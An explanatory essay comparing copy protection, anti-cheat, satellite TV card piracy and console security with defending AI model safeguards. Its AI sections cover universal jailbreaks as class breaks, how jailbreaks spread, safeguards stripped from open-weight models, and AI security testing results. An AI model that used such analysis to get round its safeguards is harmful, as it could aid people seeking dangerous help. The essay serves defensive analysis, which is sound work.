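# Lessons from copy protection and anti-cheat for defending AI model safeguards

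## What is being compared, and how to tell whether a defense held

Copy protection and anti-cheat are meant to control what people do with software, films and games on their own machines. Software publishers turned to copy protection when cheap microcomputers created a mass market in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and hobbyists have been defeating it ever since. Companies that offer AI models now have a related problem. They want their models to help with nearly everything except a few things, such as making weapons, but some users look for ways around the restrictions and share what they find. The older contests have run for decades, so they are a reasonable place to look for evidence about how long a protection on an AI model can last.

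### Four kinds of protection

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits how a buyer can copy or use a digital work. For example, a Netflix film plays in a web browser, but the viewer cannot simply save it and send it to a friend. The security engineer Ross Anderson describes the basic method in a textbook chapter, *Copyright and DRM*. The distributor encrypts the film and sends a licence separately. The licence contains the film's key, encrypted with a second key unique to that user, and a list of what the user may do. The distributor then has to trust the player app on the customer's device to follow the list.

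A PC game copied to a friend's computer often won't start, because the program checks for a valid licence. Someone who finds the code for that check can remove it to make a crack, which is an altered copy of one program with its protection removed or disabled. A bypass leaves the protection in place but makes it ineffective. Anti-tamper software, such as Denuvo in games, is code that publishers add to a program to make its copy protection hard to study or remove. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) lists the common techniques. Some detect the tools that programmers use to watch a program run. Others translate parts of the program into a private instruction set that only a built-in interpreter can read, or add false paths that make the code harder to follow.

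Anti-cheat is software and procedures that prevent, detect or punish cheating in online games. In a shooting game, a cheater may run a program that shows opponents through walls or aims the gun automatically. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied 11 popular shooting games and described how defenders check whether the game's files or memory have changed, scan for suspicious programs, and ban the offender's account or even hardware. Many anti-cheat programs are kernel-level, meaning they run with the operating system's own privileges, above those of ordinary programs.

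An AI safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using a model for harm. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain how to make a nerve agent. Developers usually stack several safeguards, an approach the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the typical stack as training that teaches the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs (often classifiers, which are models that flag or block harmful exchanges), and tracking after release. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests.

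The harm from a failed defense differs a good deal among the three fields. A cracked game costs its publisher some sales, and a cheater spoils a match for the other players, but a jailbroken model could help someone hurt people who have never used it.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Most computer security assumes an attacker who starts outside the system, perhaps with access only to a public web page, and tries to work inward. In a man-at-the-end attack, the attacker owns or controls the machine that runs the protected software. According to Basile and colleagues, this attacker can run the program in a simulator or debugger, turn its machine code back into something readable, and switch off the operating system's security features. The defender can rely only on protections inside the program and on remote servers.

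Anderson's history of early PC software shows how lopsided this is. Vendors tried plug-in hardware keys (dongles), installation tricks that spoiled ordinary copies, and checks on the configuration of the buyer's machine. Attackers could defeat most of these the same way, by following the program with a debugger and removing its calls to the protection routines. Many hobbyists did this for sport and raced to publish unprotected versions soon after a launch. Even paying customers often got the unprotected versions, which were easier to back up and often more reliable.

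So defenders mostly aim for less than prevention. Basile and colleagues write that software protection tries to delay and deter attacks by raising their expected cost and lowering their expected return. Some cryptographic techniques offer much stronger guarantees, but they slow a program down by orders of magnitude. How much delay is enough depends on what is being protected. A master key may need to stay secret forever, whereas the key to a live broadcast might need to stay secret for only five minutes. Sometimes the requirement is purely economic, for instance that running many unlicensed copies undetected should cost more than buying the licences.

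Controlling the machine is also less of an advantage for an attacker who has customers. Collins and colleagues point out that cheat sellers need their cheats to run on an ordinary copy of Windows, since few buyers would install a modified operating system. Anti-cheat software signed by Microsoft can therefore start with higher privileges than the cheat. This should in theory let the defender win, but the researchers found cheats available for all 11 games.

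The defender's position improves much more when the checks run on its own computers. Anderson's remedy for the debugger problem is to keep some critical code in a dongle, on a licence server or in the cloud, where the user cannot copy it. Without something like this, he writes, "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually". In 2008 he suggested that software offered as an online service might be the ultimate copy protection, because the customer cannot buy it, stay on one version or use it offline. The software industry has converged on that model since the early 2010s.

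AI models come in both forms. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and people use it through an account. They can send it text and read the replies, but they cannot inspect or alter it. The provider can change a filter overnight, record failed attempts to bypass it, and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or alter them on their own machine, which puts its users back in the man-at-the-end position. Online games fall in between, because part of the program runs on the player's computer and part on the company's.

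Running the checks on a server does not make a hosted model safe from jailbreaks. The provider has to accept almost any text from a very large number of strangers, and a jailbreak is text that the safeguards misjudge, so the attacker does not need access to the machine.

### Class breaks

A class break is a break that works against every copy of a system, so anyone can use one person's discovery. Schneier's 2017 essay *Class Breaks* explains the idea with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and opening one does not guarantee success with the next. But if hotel locks use electronic cards, an attacker who finds a flaw in the design may be able to make a card that opens every door. If the attacker publishes the software, anyone else can do the same.

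Basile and colleagues distinguish the phase in which attackers identify an attack from the phase in which they exploit it. Identification may take an expert months, but it only has to happen once. The expert can then put the method into a program that other people can run without knowing how it works. So even if a defense stops 99.9% of people from finding a break, almost everyone may still be able to use one that someone else found.

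Schneier compares the change with insurance. Burglaries and house fires strike a few homes a year, while a flood hits everyone in the neighbourhood or nobody. But attackers, unlike floods, study the defenses and move to the weakest point.

A universal jailbreak is the nearest equivalent in AI. It is text, so people can share it by copying and pasting, and it has a good chance of working for others because users of a hosted service mostly talk to the same few models. This also helps the defender, because one change on the server reaches every user at once. Engineers use the term "renewability" for the ability to replace a broken protection in systems already in use, and physical hotel locks have little of it.

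A class break has always had to start with a skilled person, and such people are scarce, but AI may be making their skill easier to get. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models two small programs to reverse engineer, which means working out what the programs did without their source code. They scored the results on the seven-point scale an earlier study had used for human analysts. For three of the models, a statistical test ruled out a score more than one point below the top human group on either program. One of the three, Kimi K3, is open-weight.

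This is still some way from cracking a commercial game. The test programs were small challenges, and the strongest models worked by pulling in code from all over the program, which gets harder as programs grow. A separate check on 4,000 real programs found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group, were too large for a model with a million-token working memory, even in a relatively compact form. The result is better evidence that expert labour is getting cheaper than that any particular protection is about to be broken.

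### The darknet argument

The best-known case against copy protection came from inside Microsoft. Four of its engineers, Biddle, England and colleagues, presented *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* at a DRM workshop in November 2002, and the news site LWN covered the presentation in *Microsoft examines the Darknet*. The paper uses "darknet" to mean all the networks and technologies that people use to share digital content, from file-sharing services to discs passed between friends.

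They made three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. High-bandwidth channels connect the users to one another.

Suppose a film's copy protection stops all but one of a million buyers. The one who succeeds makes a clean copy and gives it to friends, who pass it on. The other 999,999 can then get the film without having to break the protection. Princeton CITP's blog post *DarkNet* (2002) calls this "break once, infringe anywhere" and concludes that copy prevention has to be perfect wherever file sharing is widespread. It adds that independent security experts had agreed on this for years, and that the paper drew attention partly because Microsoft had previously favoured DRM.

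Biddle and colleagues' argument is narrower than the slogan. It covers only works that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, not military, industrial or personal secrets. They also argued that how well DRM works depends on the sharing network. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly, but if people could share only within small, isolated groups, even a DRM system with a class break would be "highly effective", because neither the copies nor the tool would travel far. Most real cases lie in between, where the speed of spread matters. In 2002, the sharing networks' weak spot was search. Lawsuits had effectively closed Napster, a music-sharing service that kept a central index of its users' files, and the four engineers thought that whether a global index existed might matter more than the details of a DRM design.

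Their commercial advice was to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost rather than on security. Anderson's account of how listeners and viewers moved to streaming subscriptions supports that advice. The EFF, a campaign group that opposes DRM, checked the three assumptions against the events of 2008 and judged that they still held.

The assumption that somebody will extract a clean copy is about objects that customers already hold. A copied film keeps playing whatever the studio does next. The provider of a hosted model never hands the model over, so there is no clean copy to share unless someone steals the parameters. The other two assumptions, that people want to share and that they are connected to each other, hold at least as well for jailbreaks as for films, since a jailbreak is tiny by comparison. But a jailbreak is a method, and like a cheat for an online game, it can stop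 working when the provider changes something.

The original argument still applies in two cases. The first is open-weight models, which are widely distributed by design, so one person can strip out the safeguards and share the altered model. The second is a model's answers, which can be copied even when the model can't. If a jailbreak produces a complete set of dangerous instructions, whoever has them can post them, and fixing the jailbreak afterwards doesn't remove the copies. Such copying matters less when users need new help each time, such as debugging an attack on a particular network.

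### Four measures of success

*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Schrittwieser, 2023) surveyed 571 papers on obfuscation, the practice of making code deliberately hard to understand, and reported that there is no universally accepted way to evaluate it. Most vendors' licences also forbid customers to publish tests of the products, according to Basile and colleagues. Looking at what happened after release is more practical than scoring a protection's technical design, and four outcomes are at least roughly comparable across games, films and AI models.

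Time to the first break is the measure that makes headlines, but it is easy to misread because a protection that nobody cares to attack can look strong for years. Biddle and colleagues noted that the DRM systems of their day typically lasted months to years, but mostly on material of minimal interest that was also available unprotected. The units also vary. Games are measured in calendar time from the release date, while the best public figures for AI models are hours of work by expert testers. Computer Weekly reported that the time the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours across model generations. Every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025.

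The skill and money an ordinary user needs to use a break can differ from what its discoverer needed to find it. A downloaded crack may be free. Collins and colleagues found game cheats sold by subscription for $10 to $240 a month, with customer reviews and card payment. If using a break still takes special hardware or real expertise, the class break is incomplete, and the defense is still useful even though someone has beaten it.

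Working life is the time from the release of a crack, cheat or jailbreak until the defender stops it from working. For a cracked copy of an offline game, this is effectively forever, since no later update can reach the copy. Collins and colleagues measured something close to working life for cheats by monitoring the status pages of nine sellers for 37 days and recording how often each cheat was listed as usable. Sellers want to look reliable, so these figures probably overstate how often the cheats worked.

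The last measure is the share of use affected, such as the proportion of matches with a cheater or the proportion of copies in use that are pirated. It is the closest to what the defender cares about but the hardest to get, because usually only the defender has the data.

Valorant, a free online shooter from Riot Games, shows how widely these can differ. Its anti-cheat system, Vanguard, has failed if the test is whether anyone has broken it. Cheats are on sale, and in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record*, an early 2025 update for players, Koskinas of Riot's anti-cheat team calls it "inevitable" that a player will eventually meet a cheater. Yet he put the share of ranked games with a cheater below 1% worldwide. Someone who plays ten ranked games a week would meet a cheater less than once every ten weeks on average. The median cheater in 2024 completed six games before a ban.

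Keeping cheating at that 1% takes constant effort. Riot releases no updates over its holiday break, and during the break cheating rose, briefly reaching 10% of ranked games in Brazil, before new detections brought it down. The 1% figure is Riot's own and presumably misses cheaters Riot never identified. Even so, most players would call it a success. A safeguard against nerve-agent instructions with the same record would be much harder to justify, since a single complete answer could do more damage than all the blocked attempts would have done together.

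## Film discs and satellite television: fixed secrets and replaceable ones

Riot can bring cheating back down after a holiday because it can update its software on every player's computer. Companies that protect films and television have varied widely in this ability, known as renewability. Once DVD's protection was broken, the studios behind it could change almost nothing. The companies behind Blu-ray could change new discs but not those already sold, and satellite broadcasters could send new code to the equipment in customers' homes. All of them sold entertainment to people at home, so comparing them gives some idea of how much renewability helps.

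### DVD: the same secrets in every player

Film studios were nervous about digital discs because people can copy a digital file repeatedly without losing quality, unlike a videotape. In 1996 the studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), an encryption system from Matsushita and Toshiba, and the first discs went on sale in early 1997. Anderson writes in *Copyright and DRM* that the industry added CSS at the last minute and designed it in a rush.

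To play a CSS disc, a machine needs the decryption method and a set of keys, some stored on the disc and some inside the player. Manufacturers licensed the method and the player keys and promised to keep them confidential. By 2000 there were hundreds of licensees, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*. A single poorly protected product from any of them could expose the secret.

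Anderson describes how a related feature, region codes, gave player manufacturers a reason to neglect security. The codes were supposed to stop an American disc from playing on a European machine, but customers preferred players that let them switch this off. Every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second least secure player on the market, which would be weak enough to please buyers while Hollywood's complaints went to the maker of the least secure one.

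In September 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online reverse engineered a licensed player that ran on Windows. They found the encryption method and keys and used them to write a program called DeCSS, which Johansen posted on his website. An expert for the studios later used it to copy a shop-bought film to a hard drive in 20 to 45 minutes, with a picture virtually identical to the original.

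The studios had no good way to repair the damage. New keys would not have helped much, because the encryption was weak. CSS used 40-bit keys to comply with US export rules, which gives about a trillion possible keys. But according to Anderson, the design was so poor that the effective length was only 16 bits, and a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities almost instantly. More than five million American households already owned players that couldn't have read new discs with stronger encryption, and those players had no connection through which a manufacturer could send new software. No change to new discs would have protected the 4,000 or so films already on sale.

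### Going to court over DeCSS

The studios turned to the law instead. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, bans trafficking in tools whose main purpose is to get around copy protection. The film industry wrote to websites demanding that they remove DeCSS, but some refused, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, who had posted the program on the website of his magazine, *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*.

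Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take DeCSS down while the case went on. Corley complied but kept a list of links to other sites that offered it and urged readers all over the world to post more copies. By July the list had nearly 500 entries. In August Kaplan ruled for the studios. He reasoned that the constitutional protection of speech is relevant to computer code because code can express ideas, but that Congress may still regulate what the code does. He barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it, and the appeals court upheld the order in November 2001.

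Kaplan compared an illegal printing press to a poisoned well and DeCSS to a contagious disease. Closing the well ends the outbreak, but a contagious disease keeps spreading after doctors find the first patient because each new patient can infect others. In the same way, he wrote, everyone who downloads DeCSS can copy films and pass on the program as easily as its author could.

For Kaplan this was a reason to act against people who spread such tools. It was also a reason to doubt that his order would work. Corley's lawyers argued that an injunction would come too late because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he wrote that someone about to burn a pasture can't excuse himself by pointing to an approaching wildfire. If he accepted the argument, anyone who expected an injunction could defeat it by persuading enough other people to break the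 law too.

That is a sensible basis for a legal rule, and it settled what American websites could publish, but it did not stop DeCSS from circulating. Anderson thinks the injunctions only spread the program further, because people saw them as censorship and put the code on T-shirts and into songs. Someone wrote an epic poem about it in haiku stanzas, according to the news article *Copy-Protection Game Changes From Whac-A-Mole to Keep Away* (2007), and by then many other programs could copy DVDs. Hollywood's lawyers also persuaded the Norwegian government to prosecute Johansen, but an appeal court acquitted him in 2003.

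### Blu-ray: revoking a player

The industry prepared for the next break when it designed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects films on Blu-ray and its defunct rival, HD DVD. AACS uses a public, well-tested cipher, so attackers have no secret method to discover. The keys inside the players are still secret, and the designers assumed that some would leak. The licensing body, AACS LA, can therefore revoke a player so that it can't open discs made afterward.

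Each disc holds a block of data from which a player calculates the disc's "media key", which helps to unlock the film. Revocation is harder on a disc than in a broadcast, because a disc player may never be online and can't be relied on to remember past instructions, so it has to work from the disc being played and the keys installed at the factory. Encrypting the media key separately for every player that may still use it would be simple but could take up most of the disc. AACS has room for about two billion players, and each encrypted copy takes 16 bytes, so the list could fill about 34 gigabytes of a disc that holds 50 at most.

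AACS uses a much shorter method, which Naor, Naor and Lotspiech set out in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. It relies on giving each player the means to calculate keys that belong to the others. AACS LA (2019) describes the full version in its specification, but a system with only eight players is enough to see how it works:

1. AACS LA creates a "leaf key" for each of the eight players. Each player can calculate the other seven leaf keys, but not its own.
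2. Someone extracts the keys from player 3 and publishes them.
3. On new discs, AACS LA encrypts the media key just once, using leaf key 3.
4. Players 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 can all calculate leaf key 3, so they open the disc as usual. Player 3 can't, and neither can any copying program that relies on its keys.

A player can calculate most of its seven leaf keys instead of storing them. Player 5, for example, holds one key from which it can calculate leaf keys 1 to 4, another for 7 and 8, and leaf key 6 itself. The calculation works in only one direction, so the player can't work back from these to a key it isn't supposed to have.

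If player 6 leaks as well, leaf key 3 is no longer enough, because player 6 knows it. AACS LA then uses extra sets of keys that exist only within each half of the system. It encrypts the media key once with a key that only players 1, 2 and 4 can derive, and once with a key that only 5, 7 and 8 can derive. In general, revoking *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 encrypted copies, however many players there are. AACS LA puts the average at 1.28 copies per revocation, so revoking a thousand scattered players would add about 20 kilobytes of key data to each disc.

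This solves the problem of space. But revocation affects only discs pressed afterwards, and the leaked keys still open every older disc. AACS LA also has to find out which player leaked them. Its rules let several devices share one set of keys, so revoking one of those devices revokes them all.

### The 2007 key dispute

Attackers tested the system almost immediately, and keys for individual films began to appear online around the end of 2006. In February 2007 a Doom9 forum member called Arnezami published a "processing key", an intermediate key that players use to calculate the media key. Arnezami said it could decrypt every existing HD DVD and Blu-ray disc, as Freedom to Tinker reported at the time.

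In April AACS LA's lawyers began demanding that websites remove the key, and the demands made it famous. Unlike DeCSS, which was a program, the key was a single number that people could write in 32 characters. When the news-sharing site Digg deleted posts containing it, users flooded the front page with new ones, and on 1 May Digg gave up deleting them. People printed the number on T-shirts and set it to music, much as they had with DeCSS.

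This time AACS LA could stop using that key on new discs. It is hard to tell from a processing key alone which player it came from, but the attackers had hardly tried to hide which software players they were using, according to the cryptographer Hal Finney, whom Metzger (2007) quoted in *AACS and Processing Key*. The makers of the affected software then had to get new keys to their customers. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, explained that they also had to restructure the program, because attackers could otherwise repeat their earlier analysis step by step and extract the new keys (quoted by the Technology Liberation Front in *felten on drm and security through obscurity*, 2007).

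This process was slow because the licence agreement entitled manufacturers to 90 days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys. The first discs that shut out the leaked keys were not due in shops until 22 May. A few customers got them early and confirmed that the old keys did not work on them. But on 17 May, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying software to handle the new discs. CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) gives the likely explanation that SlySoft had already extracted keys from another player and kept them secret until it needed them. AACS LA could identify that player and revoke its keys too, but it would first have to give another 90 days' notice.

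Princeton's CITP had been predicting such a slow meltdown. In one post, it assumed that attackers break a new player at random moments, once every *C* days on average, so the chance of *t* days passing without a new break is e^(−*t*/*C*). If attackers average one break a month and revocation takes 90 days, they have about a 95% chance of breaking another player in that time. Even if they average one every 90 days, the chance is 63%, and they can save any spare keys for later. Changing the licence could shorten the notice period, but factories would still need at least several weeks to press and ship new discs.

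CITP's *AACS* (2007) points out that AACS LA could sometimes have a reason not to revoke a player it knew was compromised. Suppose an attacker keeps a player's keys secret and publishes only the keys to particular films. Revoking the player would protect new releases, but the attacker would then have no reason to keep the player's keys secret, and publishing them would open every older disc that was still safe. A clever attacker would release film keys just slowly enough that revocation would do more harm than good.

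Blu-ray's second layer of protection, BD+, was meant to make the defense more flexible. It let a disc carry its own small program, which the player ran in a virtual machine (a simulated computer). The program could check for signs that the player was not genuine. It could also repair parts of the picture that the studio had deliberately damaged, so a copier who skipped the program would get a spoiled film. If attackers worked out how to copy one film, the studio could put different code on the next one without waiting for anyone to update a player.

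The first BD+ discs came out in the autumn of 2007, and by March 2008 SlySoft was selling software that could copy them. Studios put new versions of the BD+ code on later discs, and SlySoft had to update its software in response. BD+ let studios change more than a list of keys, but each change had to wait for a new disc, and attackers could then study it for as long as they liked.

### Satellite television: new code over the air

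Pay-television companies planned for security breaches by putting most of their secrets in a cheap, replaceable smart card. The set-top box unscrambled the picture, while the card controlled which channels the customer could watch and supplied the box with constantly changing keys. When pirates cloned the card, the company could send out a new one without replacing the box.

In the 1990s, though, each card cost several dollars and subscriptions were usually under $20 a month, so the companies didn't want to replace cards more than once a year. Pirates needed only months to copy a new design. By mid-1995 the main British satellite broadcaster, Sky, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards, according to Anderson.

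So the companies looked for ways to stop pirate cards without posting millions of new ones. One of the most effective was to broadcast a message that the cards would run as a program. This let a company upgrade every genuine card at once. It could also shut out copies that differed slightly from genuine cards. If a calculation gave a different answer on a pirate card, the company could make the viewing keys depend on it, and the pirate's customers would lose their picture. Eurocrypt, a European system, used a tree of keys to shut out a leaked card. Its operator could change the keys of ten million customers with fewer than fifty messages.

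DirecTV, the largest American satellite broadcaster, made the best-known use of this power. From late 1996 to early 1999 its receivers came with a smart card known as the H card, which pirates learned to reprogram to unlock every channel. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes the contest that followed. DirecTV broadcast a program that searched the cards for pirate code and damaged it, and the pirates responded by locking their cards against changes. DirecTV then sent a few bytes of data to all H cards and set the receivers to reject any card without them, so pirates had to add the data to keep watching.

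DirecTV made 63 updates. By the time these stopped in November 2000, pirates had realised that the updates together formed a program that could disable their cards on command. DirecTV gave the command on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. It permanently changed the memory of the hacked cards, which made them useless.

Nobody published a reliable count of the cards the attack disabled. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* quotes one account of tens of thousands and mentions another estimate of 100,000, or 98% of the pirates' access. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported hundreds of thousands. A pirate website put the share at 75 to 80% of hacked cards, according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*. That figure is probably the best of these estimates, because it dates from shortly after the attack and comes from people with no obvious reason to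 flatter DirecTV. DirecTV claimed about 9.5 million subscribers, so 100,000 cards would equal roughly 1% of its subscriber count.

DirecTV called the strike its most successful countermeasure by far, but the pirates were soon back. Hacked versions of the newer HU card, which the strike did not target, were already turning up. The strike reportedly did not affect pirates who used a PC to imitate a card. Dozens of websites were soon selling workarounds, and some advertised a "Black Sunday Fix", as Next TV reported in *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates*. DirecTV's spokesman described such countermeasures as "a short-term solution".

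The prices help to explain why. In an undercover operation that ended in June 1999, American customs agents sold more than 3,500 pirate cards, and the Department of Justice reported black-market prices of about $325 to $425 each. Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes Back* put the price of a full package of channels at more than $200 a month. A buyer who would otherwise have paid for the full package therefore recovered the price of a pirate card within about two months. Most buyers probably wouldn't have paid for it, which also makes estimates of the industry's losses doubtful. But even a buyer who expected DirecTV to disable the card within a year might have thought it a good deal.

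### Sharing live keys and pictures

As cards became harder to copy, pirates turned to methods that used a genuine card. At any moment, the key that a card passes to its set-top box is the same for every customer watching the same programme, so one subscriber can record the keys and give them to others. In the 1990s hobbyists posted recorded keys online so that people could unscramble programmes they had taped. Few viewers wanted to build the adapter needed to connect a computer to the television, and Anderson calls the practice a minor nuisance.

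Home broadband made it much more practical to share keys live. A pirate could put a genuine card in a server and send its keys to paying customers during the broadcast. In the Eurocrypt system, a 60-bit key changed about every half second, so sharing it required about 120 bits a second, far less than even a dial-up connection could carry. Replacing all the cards did not solve this, because the pirate received a new one too. Operators could encrypt the link between a card and its own box, or look for the card that was supplying the keys and switch it off.

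Faster internet connections then let pirates do without the keys. In restreaming, a genuine box unscrambles the picture, and the pirate sends that picture over the internet to anyone who pays. The customers need no card or satellite dish, so the operator has nothing in their homes to update. It can still trace the stream to a subscriber's account, for instance by hiding a different mark in each subscriber's picture, and then close that account. The pirate can open another, but viewers may miss the end of a live match while the stream is down.

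### What renewability bought

CSS kept DVDs reasonably safe for about two and a half years. Once it was broken, the studios could not restore the protection. DVDs prospered anyway, and by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from selling them. Copying was slow at first. The studios' expert spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the picture after compressing a film, and needed about six hours to swap one film for another online. Many people presumably preferred to buy the disc. The studios could tolerate the permanent loss of protection because each copy did them only a little harm.

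AACS gave the defender more options, and revocation did make the famous number useless on new discs. For a time, people who wanted to copy those discs had to rely on a company that kept its keys secret, which was less convenient than looking up a public number. But the first round of revocation did not protect new films for even a day after they went on sale, and it could not protect films that people had already bought.

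Renewability helped satellite companies more, largely because they were selling access to programmes they had not yet broadcast. A leaked AACS key stays useful for as long as someone owns an old disc, but a hacked satellite card is useful only for future broadcasts, so when DirecTV disabled a card, its owner could no longer use it to watch the Super Bowl.

Yet updates alone did not end card cloning. Anderson gives much of the credit to later cards with secret algorithms built into the chip, which only a few laboratories could copy. The industry hired many of those laboratories as consultants and watched the rest. It also took the main pirates to court, and Sky's private detectives tracked one of them to New Zealand after he escaped from an open prison. Updates over the air limited losses while the companies pursued these slower measures.

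Replaceable secrets stopped helping much once pirates began to resell the video itself. Even then, cutting off a restream halfway through a football match protects most of what the broadcaster is selling, because few people will pay to watch the second half the next day. With a film, one complete recording is enough for pirates to keep supplying copies.

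## Game consoles: hardware that held, and hobbyists who were given a way in

Someone who wants to play copied games on a console usually has to get past the console itself, whereas a pirate who resells a live football match never has to touch the viewer's equipment. If protection can last on any machine that an attacker owns, it should last on a console, because the maker has unusually strong control over it. Microsoft and Sony each control the design of the chips, write the operating system and run the online service.

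Console makers also have good reason to spend money on security. They sell consoles below cost and earn the money back on games, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). They therefore lose money on anyone who plays only copied games or buys a console to use as a cheap computer.

### Three consoles

The table counts from the month each console first went on sale. "Homebrew" is software that hobbyists write without the maker's approval.

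| Console | On sale | First public break | What it allowed | Could the maker repair consoles already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | November 2001 | About 4 months | Linux, homebrew and copied games | No |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 3 years 9 months | Homebrew and copied games | Partly |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Over 10 years (partial), over 12 years (full) | Partial: control of the part that runs apps. Full: control of early models | Partial: yes. Full: no |

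The original Xbox was essentially a PC, which Microsoft built from standard parts on a tight schedule. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) explains how its protection failed. When the console started, a short program hidden in one of its chips was supposed to confirm that nobody had altered the operating system. To save money, Microsoft kept this program outside the main processor. Andrew Huang, a PhD student at MIT, built a device that read the data moving between the chips, which Microsoft's engineers had assumed was too fast for anyone to read.

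After Huang published his findings, other people saw that the check did nothing, apparently because Microsoft had replaced its planned cipher with one that could not detect changes. Companies were soon selling modchips, small add-on chips that made the console accept unapproved software. Microsoft changed the key and the check in later consoles, but hackers defeated those too. Microsoft could not change the hidden program in consoles it had already sold.

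Sony was friendlier to hobbyists. It let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, a free operating system, which ran under a supervising program called a hypervisor that kept it away from parts of the hardware. For more than three years nobody publicly broke the console's protection. Michael Steil, who wrote the Xbox article, gives the dates of what happened next in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010):

- **September 2009:** Sony began selling a slimmer model without the Linux option.
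- **January 2010:** George Hotz, who had earlier unlocked the iPhone, got into the hypervisor, though this did not lead to a working break of the whole system.
- **April 2010:** Sony removed Linux from older consoles with an update that owners had to install to keep using online features.
- **August 2010:** An Australian company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let the console run copied games and homebrew. Hobbyists worked out how it did this and made other devices do the same.

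In December a group called fail0verflow went much further, presenting failures in most of the console's defenses in *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010). Sony could still send out software updates, as it did to block PSJailbreak, but an update could not make exposed secrets secret again.

Microsoft took a different approach with the Xbox One. Tony Chen, one of the engineers responsible for its security, explained the design in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019). He said that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One had gone nearly six years without this happening.

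Chen's team began by assuming that the owner was the attacker. According to 3mdeb, they wanted an attack to cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600. Altering the inside of a modern processor takes equipment worth thousands of dollars, so they trusted only the processor. They assumed an attacker could read or replace anything on the hard drive or in memory, and could connect equipment to every pin on every chip.

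Microsoft also planned for parts of the system to fail. Each layer of software had its own protection, and the keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not unlock later updates or games. The abstract of *Hacking the Xbox One*, a 2026 talk at the RE//verse conference, describes these layers as "disposable". The exception was the boot ROM, the first program to run when the console starts. It is a permanent part of the chip, so Microsoft made it very small and gave it extra defenses.

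Both parts of the plan faced a real attack in 2024, when Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released an exploit that gave users control of the part of the console that runs apps. The exploit did not allow piracy, according to Wccftech's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. Microsoft fixed the flaw and withdrew the app the exploit relied on, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

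The full break came in March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed he could defeat the boot ROM with a physical attack on the chip. This gave him control of everything that loads afterwards, and Microsoft can't repair the affected consoles. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says the attack works on early Xbox One hardware. Gaasedelen needed custom equipment and automated runs that restarted the console up to millions of times.

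That is far more effort than $600 worth of games would justify. But the limit matters most for the people who use a break, and their costs can fall once someone else has done the research. TechSpot reported speculation that developers might turn the method into something like a modchip, but said the practical threat to Microsoft was limited because newer consoles had largely replaced the Xbox One. Even if a cheap modchip appears, the protection will have lasted through the years when Microsoft sold most of its games for the console.

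### Would hobbyists have left it alone?

Steil thinks Microsoft made a strategic mistake with the original Xbox as well as technical ones. It used the same security system to keep out Linux users, homebrew developers and people who copied games, which gave groups with little in common a reason to work together. Steil argues that the PlayStation 2 had fewer attackers because Sony officially supported Linux on it.

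By 2010 he had turned this into a general claim. In *Playstation 3 Hacking* he listed 13 devices, mostly consoles, and argued that skilled hobbyists usually break a device to run their own software, and that pirates then reuse their work. He suggested that nobody would have hacked the PlayStation 3 if Sony had kept the Linux option.

The timing fits the idea that hackers targeted the PlayStation 3 because Sony removed Linux. The fail0verflow group reprinted Steil's table in its talk but changed the PlayStation 3's time from four years to 12 months, counting from when Sony closed the console to hobbyists. By that count, it lasted as long as the Xbox 360, which never had official Linux support. The group also said the removal of Linux was its motive, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. At least some of the flaws it found had presumably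 been there since 2006, so the main change was probably how hard people looked for them.

But the PlayStation 3 is weaker evidence for the role of pirates. PSJailbreak was a commercial product, and Steil concedes that piracy seems to have been a key motive for it. Readers who commented on his article doubted that a company could have developed it within four months of the April update. Hotz had used the Linux option to look for a way in. Official access can give attackers a starting point, and removing it can annoy the people most able to retaliate.

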